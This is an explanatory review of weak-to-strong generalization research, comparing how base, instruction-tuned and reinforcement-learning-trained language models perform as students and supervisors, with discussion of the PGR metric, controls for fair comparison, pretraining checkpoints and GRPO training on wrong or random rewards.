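# Base, instruction-tuned and RLHF models as students and supervisors in weak-to-strong generalization

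## Weak-to-strong experiments and the stages of training a language model

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise models whose work they cannot check, and they needed a stand-in because the problem was hard to study directly. Developers shape chat models largely by having people rate answers, which works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, and a person can't do that for a million lines of unfamiliar code. In the experiment, a small model (the supervisor) replaces the person, and a large model (the student) replaces the system the person cannot check. The researchers have the correct answers, so they can measure the student's accuracy.

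The students in that work were base models, which had been trained only to predict text. Most models that people use and oversee have been trained further to follow instructions, to give answers that people like and, more recently, to solve problems that a computer can mark. Suppose a small model gets 60% of a set of yes-or-no science questions right, and its answers are used to train two large models, a base model and the chat model that its developer built from it. It is unclear whether the chat model would learn from the weak answers as the base model does. The chat model may already give its best answer when asked, in which case flawed labels would add little and could make it worse. Or its earlier training may have made the relevant skill easier to draw out. Few experiments compare the two directly.

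### From base model to chat model

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 family of open models on close to six trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or just more questions.

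A base model can still be very capable. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, counting a problem as solved if any of twenty attempts succeeded. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored 95.4% and its tuned version 91.5%. On the Math-500 set, tuning raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3's score from 29.0% to 67.2%, but tuning's advantage shrank as models grew.

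The next stage is supervised fine-tuning on instructions, or instruction tuning. The developer collects requests paired with good responses and trains the model to reproduce each response. The model learns the form of an exchange, and its answers become less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew sixteen answers per prompt from 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models at each stage and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces from two other models removed 62% of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks. The fine-tuned model in the ordinary Instruct line, whose data came from more sources, was 38% less diverse than the base model.

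Preference training uses comparisons between responses, rather than the examples that a model learns to copy in instruction tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at several responses to the same request and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

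Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. It rests on an identity that Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) set out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*. Take a reward r and a penalty β on drifting away from the starting model. The best possible policy π then satisfies

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

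Here π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to answer y for prompt x. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The difference in reward between a preferred and a rejected answer therefore equals β times the difference in how much training has raised their log-probabilities. A developer can fit that quantity to the comparisons directly. DPO also doesn't need the model to generate new answers during training, which *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes as the main way it saves work.

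The last common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the model's answer, for example by comparing a number with the correct one or running code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced it under that name as a final stage after supervised and preference tuning. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

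Scores for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct model, which Ettinger and colleagues give after every stage, show how differently the stages act.

| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality, scored by a model) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

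DPO brought the large gain in chat quality. Reinforcement learning brought the largest gain on AIME and gave some of the chat score back.

The usual explanation of weak-to-strong generalization concerns existing skill, so it matters whether reinforcement learning adds skill or makes existing skill more dependable. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), the base model succeeded in 42.5% of single attempts at maths problems, and GRPO raised that to between 70.1% and 77.1%, depending on the training problems. But with 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the base model solved 98.0% and the GRPO models 95.7% to 96.7%, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of that size. The training had turned occasional successes into regular ones. Other stages may work differently. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO raised their reasoning model's success on AIME problems even with 32 attempts allowed.

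### What "Base" and "Instruct" cover

Developers use "Instruct" for models trained with quite different combinations of these stages. The Instruct versions of Lucie-7B, a multilingual open model, were trained by instruction fine-tuning alone, according to *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025). Llama's Instruct models have also had DPO and rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best for further training), as Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. Olmo 3 Instruct went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, and its supervised stage started from a model that had already learned to write out long reasoning.

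Preference training does not always use human preferences. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues made many of the comparison pairs by treating a large model's response as the preferred one and a small model's as the rejected one, and had a GPT model judge others. Results about "RLHF models" may not apply to a model trained this way, especially results about whether training on people's approval makes a model agree too readily.

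The term "base" is also imprecise. Many developers now add a midtraining phase between pretraining and the stages above, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining data often include text in instruction format. Olmo 3's base model was deliberately trained on both instruction data and reasoning traces in this phase. A 2026 base model may therefore be closer to a chat model than the base models of 2023 were, and the difference in training between base and Instruct models may be much larger in one model family than in another.

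### The standard experiment

Burns and colleagues set a procedure that most later work follows, with variations in the models and the training method:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for some task. This is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, ones it did not see in training. These predictions are the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune the large model on the weak labels. This is the student.
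4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task with good supervision.

The second step uses new examples because a supervisor can memorise the answers it trained on, which would make its labels for those examples unrealistically good. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, split each dataset into four parts: one with correct labels to train the supervisor, one with weak labels to train the student, one with weak labels to decide when to stop training, and one with correct labels for the final test. The student's training therefore uses no correct labels. Weak labels can be soft (a probability, such as 0.7 for "yes") or hard (only the chosen answer).

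Burns and colleagues expected that a student could outperform its supervisor because of what the student learned in pretraining, even though it is trained to match the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The weak labels then only need to indicate the task. Getting a model to use a skill it already has, rather than teaching it a new one, is called elicitation.

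To score the outcome they defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 10 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.5. PGR would be 0 for a student that copied its supervisor perfectly and 1 for a student that did as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

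PGR can be misleading because its denominator, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model, can be small. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), a new training method raised PGR on GSM8K from 7.19% to 120.50% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, while accuracy rose from 75.20% to 81.50%. Those figures imply that the supervisor and ceiling were less than six points apart, so a moderate gain in accuracy produced a very large gain in PGR. The value above 100% also shows that a student can beat its "ceiling". PGR is not meaningful if the supervisor outperforms the ceiling model. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports such a case on a commonsense test, with Mistral-7B supervising Llama 3 8B. The supervisor scored 0.894 and the ceiling model 0.891.

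PGR can also mislead when comparing base and tuned students, because each student has its own ceiling and post-training can change it. Suppose a tuned student with the same 60% supervisor reached 72% accuracy against a ceiling of 84%. Its PGR would be 0.5, the same as that of the base student in the example above, even though it made fewer mistakes. A fair comparison therefore reports accuracies alongside PGR.

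### What Burns and colleagues found

The students were base models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The supervisors were mostly small pretrained models fine-tuned on the task. None of the students or supervisors had first been trained as a chat assistant. The tasks were 22 language datasets turned into two-way choices (ethics, commonsense, sentiment and so on), chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and the comparison data that OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT.

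With plain fine-tuning on weak labels, students beat their supervisors in virtually every setting, but by very different margins.

- **Language tasks.** Even the weakest supervisors left students with more than 20% of the gap recovered, and for the largest students PGR was often above 50%. Larger students recovered more.
- **Chess.** PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less.
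- **ChatGPT reward modelling.** Students usually recovered about 10%, and almost never more than 20% even when the two models were close in size.

Two changes to the training helped on some tasks. An auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the size gap between supervisor and student was widest. Training the student on the dialogue text beforehand improved reward modelling.

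The reward-modelling figure deserves the most weight for the question of real oversight, since human raters in RLHF also judge an assistant's replies. A base student might be at a particular disadvantage in this setting because it has had no training as an assistant, but this is conjecture. Burns and colleagues listed the difference between their language and reward-modelling results as an open question, and they never tried a chat model as the student. They also measured the reward model's accuracy without using it to train an assistant, so the 10% describes how well a weakly supervised reward model judges replies, not how an assistant trained against it would behave. They acknowledged other differences between their set-up and people supervising superhuman systems.

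### The pairings that researchers have tried since

A student's training history can determine whether it surpasses its supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo models. Students surpassed their supervisors only when they came from later checkpoints, and the transition was fairly abrupt. This result covers only pretraining, so it doesn't establish that instruction tuning or reinforcement learning continues the trend.

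Most open-model work has used base students. EleutherAI had Qwen1.5 0.5B supervise Llama 3 8B and found positive PGR on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) followed that set-up with twelve pairs of models on 15 of the original tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also used a base student (Qwen3-4B-Base), but with a chat model as supervisor (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat). Two of the researchers tuned four existing methods by hand on data about which chat reply people prefer, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents searching for better methods reached 0.97 within five days. One of the agents' top methods gave no clear gain when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system.

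Experiments use post-trained students mainly when the training signal is something other than ordinary weak labels. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) pairs Instruct models with larger Instruct models and transfers preferences between them. Feng and colleagues took a small model trained with reinforcement learning and transferred only the resulting change in its probabilities to students that were already post-trained. Rahman and colleagues used no supervising model and instead degraded the reward by supplying very few problems, marking answers incorrectly, or deriving the reward from the student's own outputs. Their students included Qwen base models, but for Llama they used Instruct models because the base models did not reliably produce answers in the required format. They also fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama models on written-out reasoning before training them on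 the same kinds of weak reward.

The grid below sorts these experiments by the training stage each model had reached before the weak-to-strong training, ignoring any fine-tuning of the supervisor on the task. A dash marks a pairing that none of these experiments used. Neighbouring cells also differ in model family, task and training signal, so a higher PGR in one cell is weak evidence about the effect of training stage.

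| Student | Base supervisor | Instruct or chat supervisor | Supervisor trained by reinforcement learning | Weak rewards, no supervising model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Burns and colleagues; EleutherAI; *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* | Wen and colleagues | – | Rahman and colleagues |
| Instruct or chat | – | *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | – | Rahman and colleagues |
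| Post-trained for reasoning | – | – | Feng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |

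## Base and instruction-tuned students trained on weak labels

Instruction tuning can change a student's accuracy before training on weak labels, its accuracy afterwards, and its strong ceiling. PGR leaves out the first of these, so it can't distinguish between accuracy gained by training on weak labels and accuracy the student already had. This problem is likely to be worse for tuned students, which can often answer questions well without further training.

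Suppose a supervisor gets 60% of questions right. An instruction-tuned student gets 74% right both before and after weak training, and its ceiling is 78%. Its performance gap recovered (PGR) is (74 − 60) / (78 − 60) = 0.78. The base version of the same model starts at 55%, reaches 70% after weak training and has a ceiling of 75%, so its PGR is 0.67. The tuned student has the higher PGR even though only the base student improved with weak training.

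Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, measure progress from the student's own starting point instead:

recovery = (student accuracy − untrained accuracy) / (strong ceiling − untrained accuracy)

In the example, the tuned student has a recovery of 0 and the base student has a recovery of 0.75. Recovery alone doesn't measure whether the student beat its supervisor, so a comparison needs both numbers.

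The difference affects results on real data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues took the smallest model in each of two families as supervisor and had it label multiple-choice questions on science and commonsense. They then trained larger models from the same family, by default starting from pretrained checkpoints, on a random sample of those labels. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks and the PGR calculated from those averages. "PGR at start" is the PGR a student would get before training on the weak labels.

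| Student | Supervisor | Student at start | After weak labels | Ceiling | PGR at start | PGR after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| OLMo2 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.6 | 77.3 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The two OLMo2 students have almost the same PGR, but training on weak labels improved the smaller one far more. The 13-billion-parameter model would have scored 0.81 without that training. These PGRs are slightly higher than they would be under Burns and colleagues' procedure, because the supervisors were not fine-tuned on the task and therefore scored lower.

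The same experiment also trained the smallest models on their own labels, a control that few others include. OLMo2 1B went from 43.1% to 49.0%, compared with 49.6% when trained on correct labels. Qwen3 0.6B went from 52.6% to 59.2%, compared with 61.9%. Since a model's own answers contain no knowledge that the model lacks, most of this gain probably came from learning to answer this kind of question in the expected form. Instruction tuning teaches much the same thing, so a tuned model may already have some of what its base version gains from weak labels.

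Prior knowledge can't explain every case in which a student outperforms its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* considers a hypothetical student that starts at 60%, trains on the labels of a 70% supervisor and reaches 75%. Because this student started out worse than its supervisor, the labels must have contributed something. The paper attributes the gain to the two models having different knowledge, which training combines. A tuned student could fit this pattern too, but only on tasks where it starts out worse than its supervisor.

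### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

No standard correction for instruction tuning would work, because its effect on untrained accuracy varies in size and even in direction, as the Llama 3 scores in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* showed. An experimenter has to measure the starting point of each student, and a fair comparison needs at least these controls:

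- Both students come from the same model family and have the same size, and ideally the tuned one was built from the base one. They train on identical weak labels.
- Each student has a zero-shot baseline, meaning its accuracy on the task before any weak training.
- The prompt format suits both students equally well. A chat model expects its input laid out as a conversation, while a base model may need a few worked examples before it answers at all.
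- Each student has its own ceiling, from a copy in the same post-training state.

Differences in output format are hard to control for. All of the untrained models that Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested on chess puzzles scored 0.0% under their evaluation, including a 14-billion-parameter model that later reached 38.1% after training on labels from a supervisor with 6.9% accuracy. A score of zero could mean that the model can't find good moves, or only that it doesn't write them in the required notation. If a base student fails on format and its tuned version doesn't, the base student's recovery will look impressive just because it learned the format.

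One way around this, used in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), is to train a model to write worked examples for whatever task it receives, then put those examples in the base model's prompt. The base model gets a demonstration of the task without any change to its weights. The paper also notes that a tuned model has trained on a lot of additional data, so a higher score doesn't establish that the instructions themselves helped. *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners* (2023) addresses that with a baseline trained on the same preliminary data without the instructions. A weak-to-strong comparison could use both controls.

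### Why instruction tuning might help

The main argument for a tuned student is based on salience, or how readily a model represents the task the labels are meant to teach. Burns and colleagues suggest that weak-to-strong generalization is feasible when the desired concept is already salient to the student. If it isn't, the student may find it easiest to learn the supervisor's own rough rule from the data.

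EleutherAI describes this in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the truth, since the supervisor's rule produced them. The student can still end up closer to the truth if its prior favored the truth strongly enough. Instruction tuning gives a model practice at interpreting requests and producing suitable answers, so it could plausibly strengthen the prior on such tasks, but there is much less reason to expect it to help with chess.

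*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in a very simple model that a suitable prior can let a student outperform its supervisor. Both are linear regressions with a penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression). When the penalty treats all directions alike and the supervisor's penalty is the best possible, the student cannot do better than the supervisor. A student whose penalty is lighter in the directions that matter for the task can beat even that supervisor. Moniri and Hassani say that such a student's advantage might come from a better architecture or more effective pretraining. Instruction tuning is another natural candidate, though they don't analyse it.

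The closest experimental evidence comes from the reward-modelling task in the original paper. Burns and colleagues first trained base students to predict the text of the ChatGPT comparison data, without preference labels. This text included every candidate reply to each conversation, even those that raters had ranked worst. The students then trained on weak preference labels as usual. The extra step raised their accuracy, but it also raised the accuracy of models trained on correct labels, so the researchers measured PGR against a new ceiling that had been through the same step. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, a large gain for a task on which students had usually recovered about 10% of the gap. It reached 30% to 40% with early stopping at the best moment, but this is not a usable method because it requires correct labels.

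The comparison is well designed because each student is measured against its own ceiling. The extra step resembles instruction tuning, but it trained the students on the same conversations they would later judge, whereas ordinary instruction tuning covers many unrelated requests. The students also had no preference training. The experiment therefore supports the idea that training on relevant dialogue helps a student use weak labels, but it doesn't show whether a general-purpose Instruct model would have the same advantage.

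Some of the candidate replies came from people or stronger models, so a student trained to predict them could learn what a good reply looks like from authors more capable than its supervisor. No such replies would exist for a task that the student already does better than every available author. Burns and colleagues suggested avoiding this problem by collecting replies only from weaker models, but left that for later work. The same concern applies to any comparison that uses released Instruct models. For example, Olmo 3 Instruct learned partly from a larger model's responses. If it turned out to be a better student than its base version, those responses might explain some of the difference.

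#### Evidence that base students may not need the help

Other results suggest that a few examples can bring out most of the relevant skill in a large base model, which would leave instruction tuning with less to add. On seven representative language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning on correct labels with putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt. Prompting did badly for most model sizes, but for the largest models it was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. When the five examples had weak labels, the largest students did about as well as students fine-tuned on weak labels, or better, though fine-tuning with the auxiliary confidence loss generally stayed ahead. The researchers suspect that prompting benefited from tasks resembling text in the pretraining data.

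Training on weak labels can also increase salience by itself. One rough measure of salience is the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a frozen model's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the base student, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. After the student had trained on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap. A tuned student might therefore start with a more accessible representation of the correct answer but lose much of its lead as the base student trains on weak labels.

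EleutherAI tested the salience idea more directly, with mixed results. Its write-up describes the Llama 3 student and the Qwen1.5 supervisor as pretrained language models and labels neither as Instruct or Chat. EleutherAI trained each for three epochs with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights.

After the basic experiment, which gave positive PGR wherever there was room for improvement, the team tried to make the student rely more on what was salient to it. In one test, the trained student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy learned from the new labels, for two rounds. Performance did not consistently improve, although it should if the truth is what is most salient to the student. Heavily regularised probes on the student's activations did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training, as did dropping the examples on which a probe most disagreed with the weak labels.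 The confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.135 on a paired t-test).

EleutherAI takes these failures as a sign that plain weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, an instruction-tuned Llama would have little room to do better on them. The failures could also mean that what is salient to the student often differs from what is true. Without the student's zero-shot accuracies, it is hard to tell how much the weak labels contributed on any one dataset.

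On harder preference data, the student's prior judgments seem to matter more. One of the methods that AI agents found for Wen and colleagues follows the Bayesian account almost literally. It first prompts the untrained base student to judge which of two replies is better, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. It then estimates the supervisor's error rate on each kind of example, combines that estimate with the student's judgment by Bayes' rule, and trains the student on the corrected labels. After two rounds, PGR was 0.78 on a chat preference dataset where the best hand-tuned method had reached 0.23.

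This method gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the first step, where the model's preferences between production replies, before any weak training, were not strong enough to correct the labels. They had measured those preferences only with a one-token choice between A and B, and suspect that a richer way of asking would have worked better. Their explanation is a reason to try a post-trained student, because preference training should strengthen these preferences, though it could also strengthen mistaken ones.

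### What pretraining checkpoints reveal

Yao and colleagues give the most systematic evidence that a student's earlier training affects weak-to-strong generalization. They varied only pretraining and supported the experiment with a mathematical argument about starting points.

In the simplified model, an input is a list of d numbers, and the correct answer depends on how far the input extends in one particular direction, v\*. The student is also a direction, and learning means turning it towards v\*. When d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to v\*, with a correlation of about 1/√d. The proof covers hard tasks, where the answer has no linear or quadratic trend along v\*. On these tasks, a student that starts at random gets too little signal relative to the noise to learn v\*, even if all its labels are correct. It therefore performs worse than the weak supervisor, which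 is assumed to have a modest but fixed correlation with the truth.

Pretraining gives the student a warm start. Yao and colleagues represent it as finding the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If that direction is close enough to v\*, the student begins in a region where even weak labels pull it towards the truth on balance. Writing r for the student's distance from v\*, the guaranteed pull is

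μr² − φr

where μ reflects how strongly the task itself draws the student in, and φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can push it off course. The expression is positive when r is larger than φ/μ. The student therefore improves quickly at first, then stalls at a distance that depends on the supervisor's errors. The worst-case region in the proof is tiny, with a radius between 0.6° and 6.1° for three example functions. In simulations it was much wider, at around 50°.

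One simulation fixed the supervisor's correlation with the truth at 0.5 and varied the student's. A student that started at 0.1 never overtook the supervisor, while students that started at 0.7 or above overtook it quickly and then levelled off. With very long training, these students drifted slowly back towards the supervisor's level.

The tests on real language models used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, and 1-billion-parameter models from the same families as supervisors. The models had to pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two replies. Each dataset supplied 4,000 examples for training on correct labels, 4,000 for weak labels and 4,000 for testing, and results were averaged over five random seeds. Weak-to-strong generalization essentially failed for roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints. The students' accuracy then rose above the supervisor's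 and levelled off, though it kept fluctuating. The OLMo checkpoints showed the same pattern.

Yao and colleagues also compared the students' accuracy with that of linear probes on the same checkpoints. Across the first 50 checkpoints, probe accuracy accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation in weak-to-strong accuracy, depending on the model and task. Pretraining loss accounted for 26% to 45%, and for slightly more than probe accuracy in one of the four cases (OLMo on helpfulness).

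That correlation supports the salience account less than it first appears to. Both curves rise early in pretraining, so they would correlate over that period even if neither caused the other. Also, according to the paper's main text, the students' accuracy comes from a linear layer on top of a frozen network. Such a student is itself a linear probe fitted to weak labels, and it would be surprising if its accuracy did not track that of a probe fitted to correct labels. However, the appendix describes fine-tuning the models, so it is not entirely clear how much of each network changed.

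The plateau is one reason to doubt that the result extends to post-training. Further pretraining eventually stopped helping, and a finished base model is well past the point where weak-to-strong generalization emerges, so instruction tuning would have to add something that the later checkpoints lacked. It might do so on these tasks, since preference training teaches a model to distinguish helpful and harmless replies. But the tuned student would then probably start with high accuracy, and the measurement problem from the beginning of this section would return.

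The mathematics points to a further complication. Apart from a small noise term, the bound that Yao and colleagues prove has the form

error after training ≤ s × (starting error) + (1 − s) × (floor)

where s falls from 1 towards 0 as training continues. The floor depends on the supervisor's bias, the task and the size of the training steps, and the starting point does not enter into it. A better start therefore reaches the floor sooner without lowering it. If post-training has already brought a student's error below the floor, the bound gets worse with every step. An upper bound can't prove that the student would actually deteriorate, but the simulated students' slow drift back towards their supervisor is consistent with it. For a sufficiently capable tuned student, the best amount of weak training could be none.

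### Whether a tuned student is harder to teach

Post-training might also make a student worse at learning from weak labels. It could make the model's behavior hard to change with a modest amount of new training. It could also distort features from pretraining that the task needs.

The worry about features has some theoretical support. In the nonlinear part of their analysis, Moniri and Hassani split the correct answer into an easy component specific to the task and a hard component that many tasks share. The supervisor can learn only the easy component. The student learns that component from the supervisor and already has the hard one from pretraining, so it outperforms the supervisor. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise treats weak labels as bringing out features that the strong model already has. On either account, the student would lose its advantage if instruction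 tuning overwrote those features.

Fine-tuning can cause this general kind of harm. Burns and colleagues cite earlier findings that it usually improves performance on data like the training data but often works poorly on different data, sometimes worse than prompting alone. They briefly tried remedies similar to those in that literature, such as averaging weights or training only some layers, and saw no strong results. These findings concern fine-tuning on single tasks, and fine-tuning on a broad mixture of instructions may do less harm.

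There is some evidence that more training can make a model a worse starting point for later training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compared two checkpoints from one pretraining run, after 4.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion tokens. After the same post-training on maths problems, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint was also more robust to attacks in which someone writes the opening of the model's reply. The researchers had picked this pair because their small tests of generalization favoured the earlier checkpoint, so the size of the gap is not typical of neighbouring checkpoints. They measured how well post-training carried over to other tasks but did not measure resistance to new labels, and the models had not been instruction-tuned beforehand.

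*Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners* tests whether instruction tuning reduces the number of examples a model needs to learn a task. It fine-tunes models on small shares of each task's training data, including one condition with about 6% and another with 1,000 examples per task. The labels in those experiments were correct. A model that adapts quickly to correct labels might adapt just as quickly to a supervisor's mistakes, so some resistance to the labels could be an advantage in a weak-to-strong experiment.

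PGR would not distinguish useful resistance from rigidity. The tuned student in the opening example scores 0.78 whether it recognises and ignores bad labels or its training has no effect. Its ceiling helps to tell these apart, since a rigid student should barely respond to correct labels either. The OLMo2 13B student, for example, gained less than a point of accuracy from weak labels, but the quality of the labels had held it back. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained it on a filtered set of weak labels. To filter them, they used a small network that estimates whether each label is right from the supervisor's internal activations, and they trained this network on correct answers from a different benchmark. With the filtered labels, the student reached 80.9%, almost its ceiling of 81.2%.

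### The missing direct comparison

A limited search found no study that uses supervised learning to train both the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same weak labels and reports both results. Work on students trained by reinforcement learning has used both kinds of model, but those students learn from rewards instead of labels.

Wen and colleagues have most of the set-up needed to compare base and instruction-tuned students. They include a zero-shot baseline with a carefully optimised prompt, and their three test sets cover chat preferences, maths and code. They did not train a tuned student alongside Qwen3-4B-Base, although a post-trained version of Qwen3-4B exists and each of their fine-tuning runs took less than two hours.

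## Students in different states trained by reinforcement learning on weak rewards

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers instead of training on ones its supervisor chose, and a reward makes some of them more likely. Training can only strengthen what the student already produces at least occasionally, so its starting state matters more directly than in supervised learning. Researchers have trained both base and post-trained students this way. The results suggest that the kind of post-training matters more than whether the student has had any, though the evidence comes mostly from small models and maths problems.

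### How a reward changes the student

Most of these experiments use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). One round of training has four steps:

1. The student writes a group of answers to the same problem, usually 8 or 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if its final result matches the label, and 0 otherwise.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage: (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
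4. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than about 20% from its previous value.

If two of eight answers match the label, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The matching answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If none or all of the answers match, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that problem.

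In supervised fine-tuning, every wrong label pulls the student towards a wrong answer, but in GRPO, a wrong label has no effect unless the student gives that same wrong answer in one of its attempts. This suggests that wrong labels have the most influence when they match mistakes the student already tends to make.

### Learning from eight problems

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen base models and Llama Instruct models on maths, science and graph puzzles. Graph puzzles are rare in pretraining data. For each student, they kept only problems it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so that a group of answers would usually contain both successes and failures. In the scarce-data runs, the student trained on the same eight problems for 496 updates.

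The training reward counts as saturated at the first step where it reached 99% of its maximum. The table gives that step and the percentage points gained by then. Gains were measured on MATH-500 after training on maths and on SCP-Hard (50 held-out science problems) after training on science.

| Student | Saturation step, maths | Gain on MATH-500 | Saturation step, science | Gain on SCP-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
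| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 302 | 29.7 | 268 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (base) | 170 | 32.1 | 161 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 61 | 1.8 |

None of these students gained more than two points on these tests after saturation. The Qwen students did about as well on maths when trained on eight problems as on 2,048, while Llama needed at least 512 for meaningful gains. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama quickly memorised the eight answers without learning much that it could use elsewhere.

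Models that saturated early did not always learn less. On graph puzzles, an 8-billion-parameter Llama Instruct model saturated at step 29 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model at step 150. Llama gained slightly more than Qwen on one type of puzzle (10.1 points against 8.3) and far less on the other (1.8 against 19.8).

Some of Qwen's large gains on maths may also come from learning the answer format. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 base models on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 3.8% and the 0.5-billion-parameter model 23.4%. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at maths, so its low score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format.

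### Wrong labels and random rewards

Rahman and colleagues next gave students 2,048 problems and replaced a share of the correct labels with wrong ones. Each wrong label was the student's most common wrong answer in 96 sampled responses. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most students did nearly as well as with correct labels. Qwen students still improved on maths and science with 70% wrong. Llama students on maths and science, and Qwen students on graph puzzles, did worse once at least 50% of labels were wrong. On maths, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong labels, so it was learning wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

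Being a base model does not by itself make a student robust to wrong labels. Qwen base models tolerated many of them in subjects that their pretraining covered well, but not in graph puzzles, which it barely covered.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained another base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only on labels they had classified as wrong. Its MATH-500 accuracy still rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct labels. Rewards assigned by a virtual coin flip raised it by 21.4 points.

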